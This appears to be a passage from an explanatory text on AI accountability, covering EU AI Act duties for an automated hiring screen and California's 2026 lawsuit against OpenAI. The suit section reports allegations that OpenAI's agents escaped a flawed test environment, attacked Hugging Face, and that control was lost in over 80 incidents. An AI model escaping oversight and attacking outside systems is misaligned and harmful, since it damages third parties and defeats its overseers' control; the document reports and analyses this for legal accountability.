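As the deployer, the employer must follow the instructions and monitor the screen in use. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. It must keep the screen's logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it uses the screen to make or help make decisions about them. If the screen poses a serious risk, the employer must stop using it and inform the provider. A rejected applicant can ask for an explanation of the screen's part in certain important decisions.

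The deployer must also assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority. Toolkit makers can only advise a company to give its staff authority. But the deployer's duty covers only the people who oversee the screen at the employer, so it wouldn't help the vendor's data scientist delay a release.

The act also deals with some of the problems between suppliers. An employer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants. Companies that supply components for a high-risk system must agree in writing to give the provider the information and technical access it needs.

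Suppliers of free and open-source components are mostly exempt from this requirement. The exemption is reasonable for a few volunteers who can't know where their code will end up, but it leaves the provider to test the code. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) suggests that policymakers consider how companies and developers release open-source systems when deciding who should address the harm.

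In the hiring example, the act places duties about the goal and the data mainly on the vendor, and duties about daily use, including the effects of the threshold, mainly on the employer. It regulates the purchase less closely. An explanation does not give an applicant a way to appeal. EU data protection law gives people a right to contest some fully automated decisions, but this may not help if a recruiter made the final choice.

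The European Commission's proposal to postpone the high-risk rules, possibly until December 2027, would also delay these duties. During any delay, applicants would have to rely on older laws on discrimination and data protection. The critics' claim that nothing binds the people in charge would still be wrong, but closer to the truth.

Fines under the act go to public authorities, so compensation has to be sought separately. The EU's revised product liability directive treats software as a product and applies to products sold after December 9, 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a lost job interview. The woman would probably need to bring a discrimination claim against the employer, even if the vendor contributed more to the harm.

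### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over its AI agents' attack on the Hugging Face platform in July. The case shows how a government can try to hold a company responsible without first working out which employee was to blame.

The suit names as defendants the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 "Does", placeholders for parties the state may identify later. It names no engineer or executive. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares.

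His account of the attack covers both usual conditions for blame, control and knowledge. He alleges that OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment and deliberately left out protections that it builds into its public products. He also alleges that the company had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and rejects the description of the AI systems as "rogue". Nissenbaum's warning about people who blame the computer applies here, because it is easier to forget who decided to run an agent when it acts unexpectedly.

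Bonta also blames a culture that put growth and rapid development before safety. That charge suits a case against a company, since many small decisions can add up to a culture even if none of them was reckless. It would be a poor basis for blaming a particular engineer, who may have objected.

These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes how the suit portrays it. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), a company spokesperson said the suit appears to single OpenAI out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He added that OpenAI had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The claim about other labs might matter to a judge deciding what precautions were reasonable, but a risk that every company knows about is also foreseeable.

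The state wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, repayment of money improperly obtained, and the surrender of any profits from those practices. It also asks for up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named companies, the penalty would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, a tiny sum for OpenAI. The penalty could be much larger if the court instead counted the people the company misled. Even so, the orders could affect OpenAI more than the penalties.

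The EU's AI Act gives providers and deployers specific tasks before anyone is harmed, so a company can find out in advance what it has to do. The California laws behind Bonta's suit are much older and more general. They can cover conduct that nobody thought to list, but companies have less warning of what they require, and a court may take years to decide a case.

The suit also shows a legal risk in overselling safety work. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's assurances about monitoring and secure testing were misleading, and that the company broke its internal policies. A vendor might face a similar complaint if it cited its use of an ethics toolkit to advertise its hiring screen as fair but had ignored the toolkit's results.

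A judgment against OpenAI would establish that the company was liable, but not who inside it deserved blame. If the court ordered better monitoring, managers would still have to decide which employees could stop an experiment, and whether those employees would first have to ask the people who wanted it to continue.
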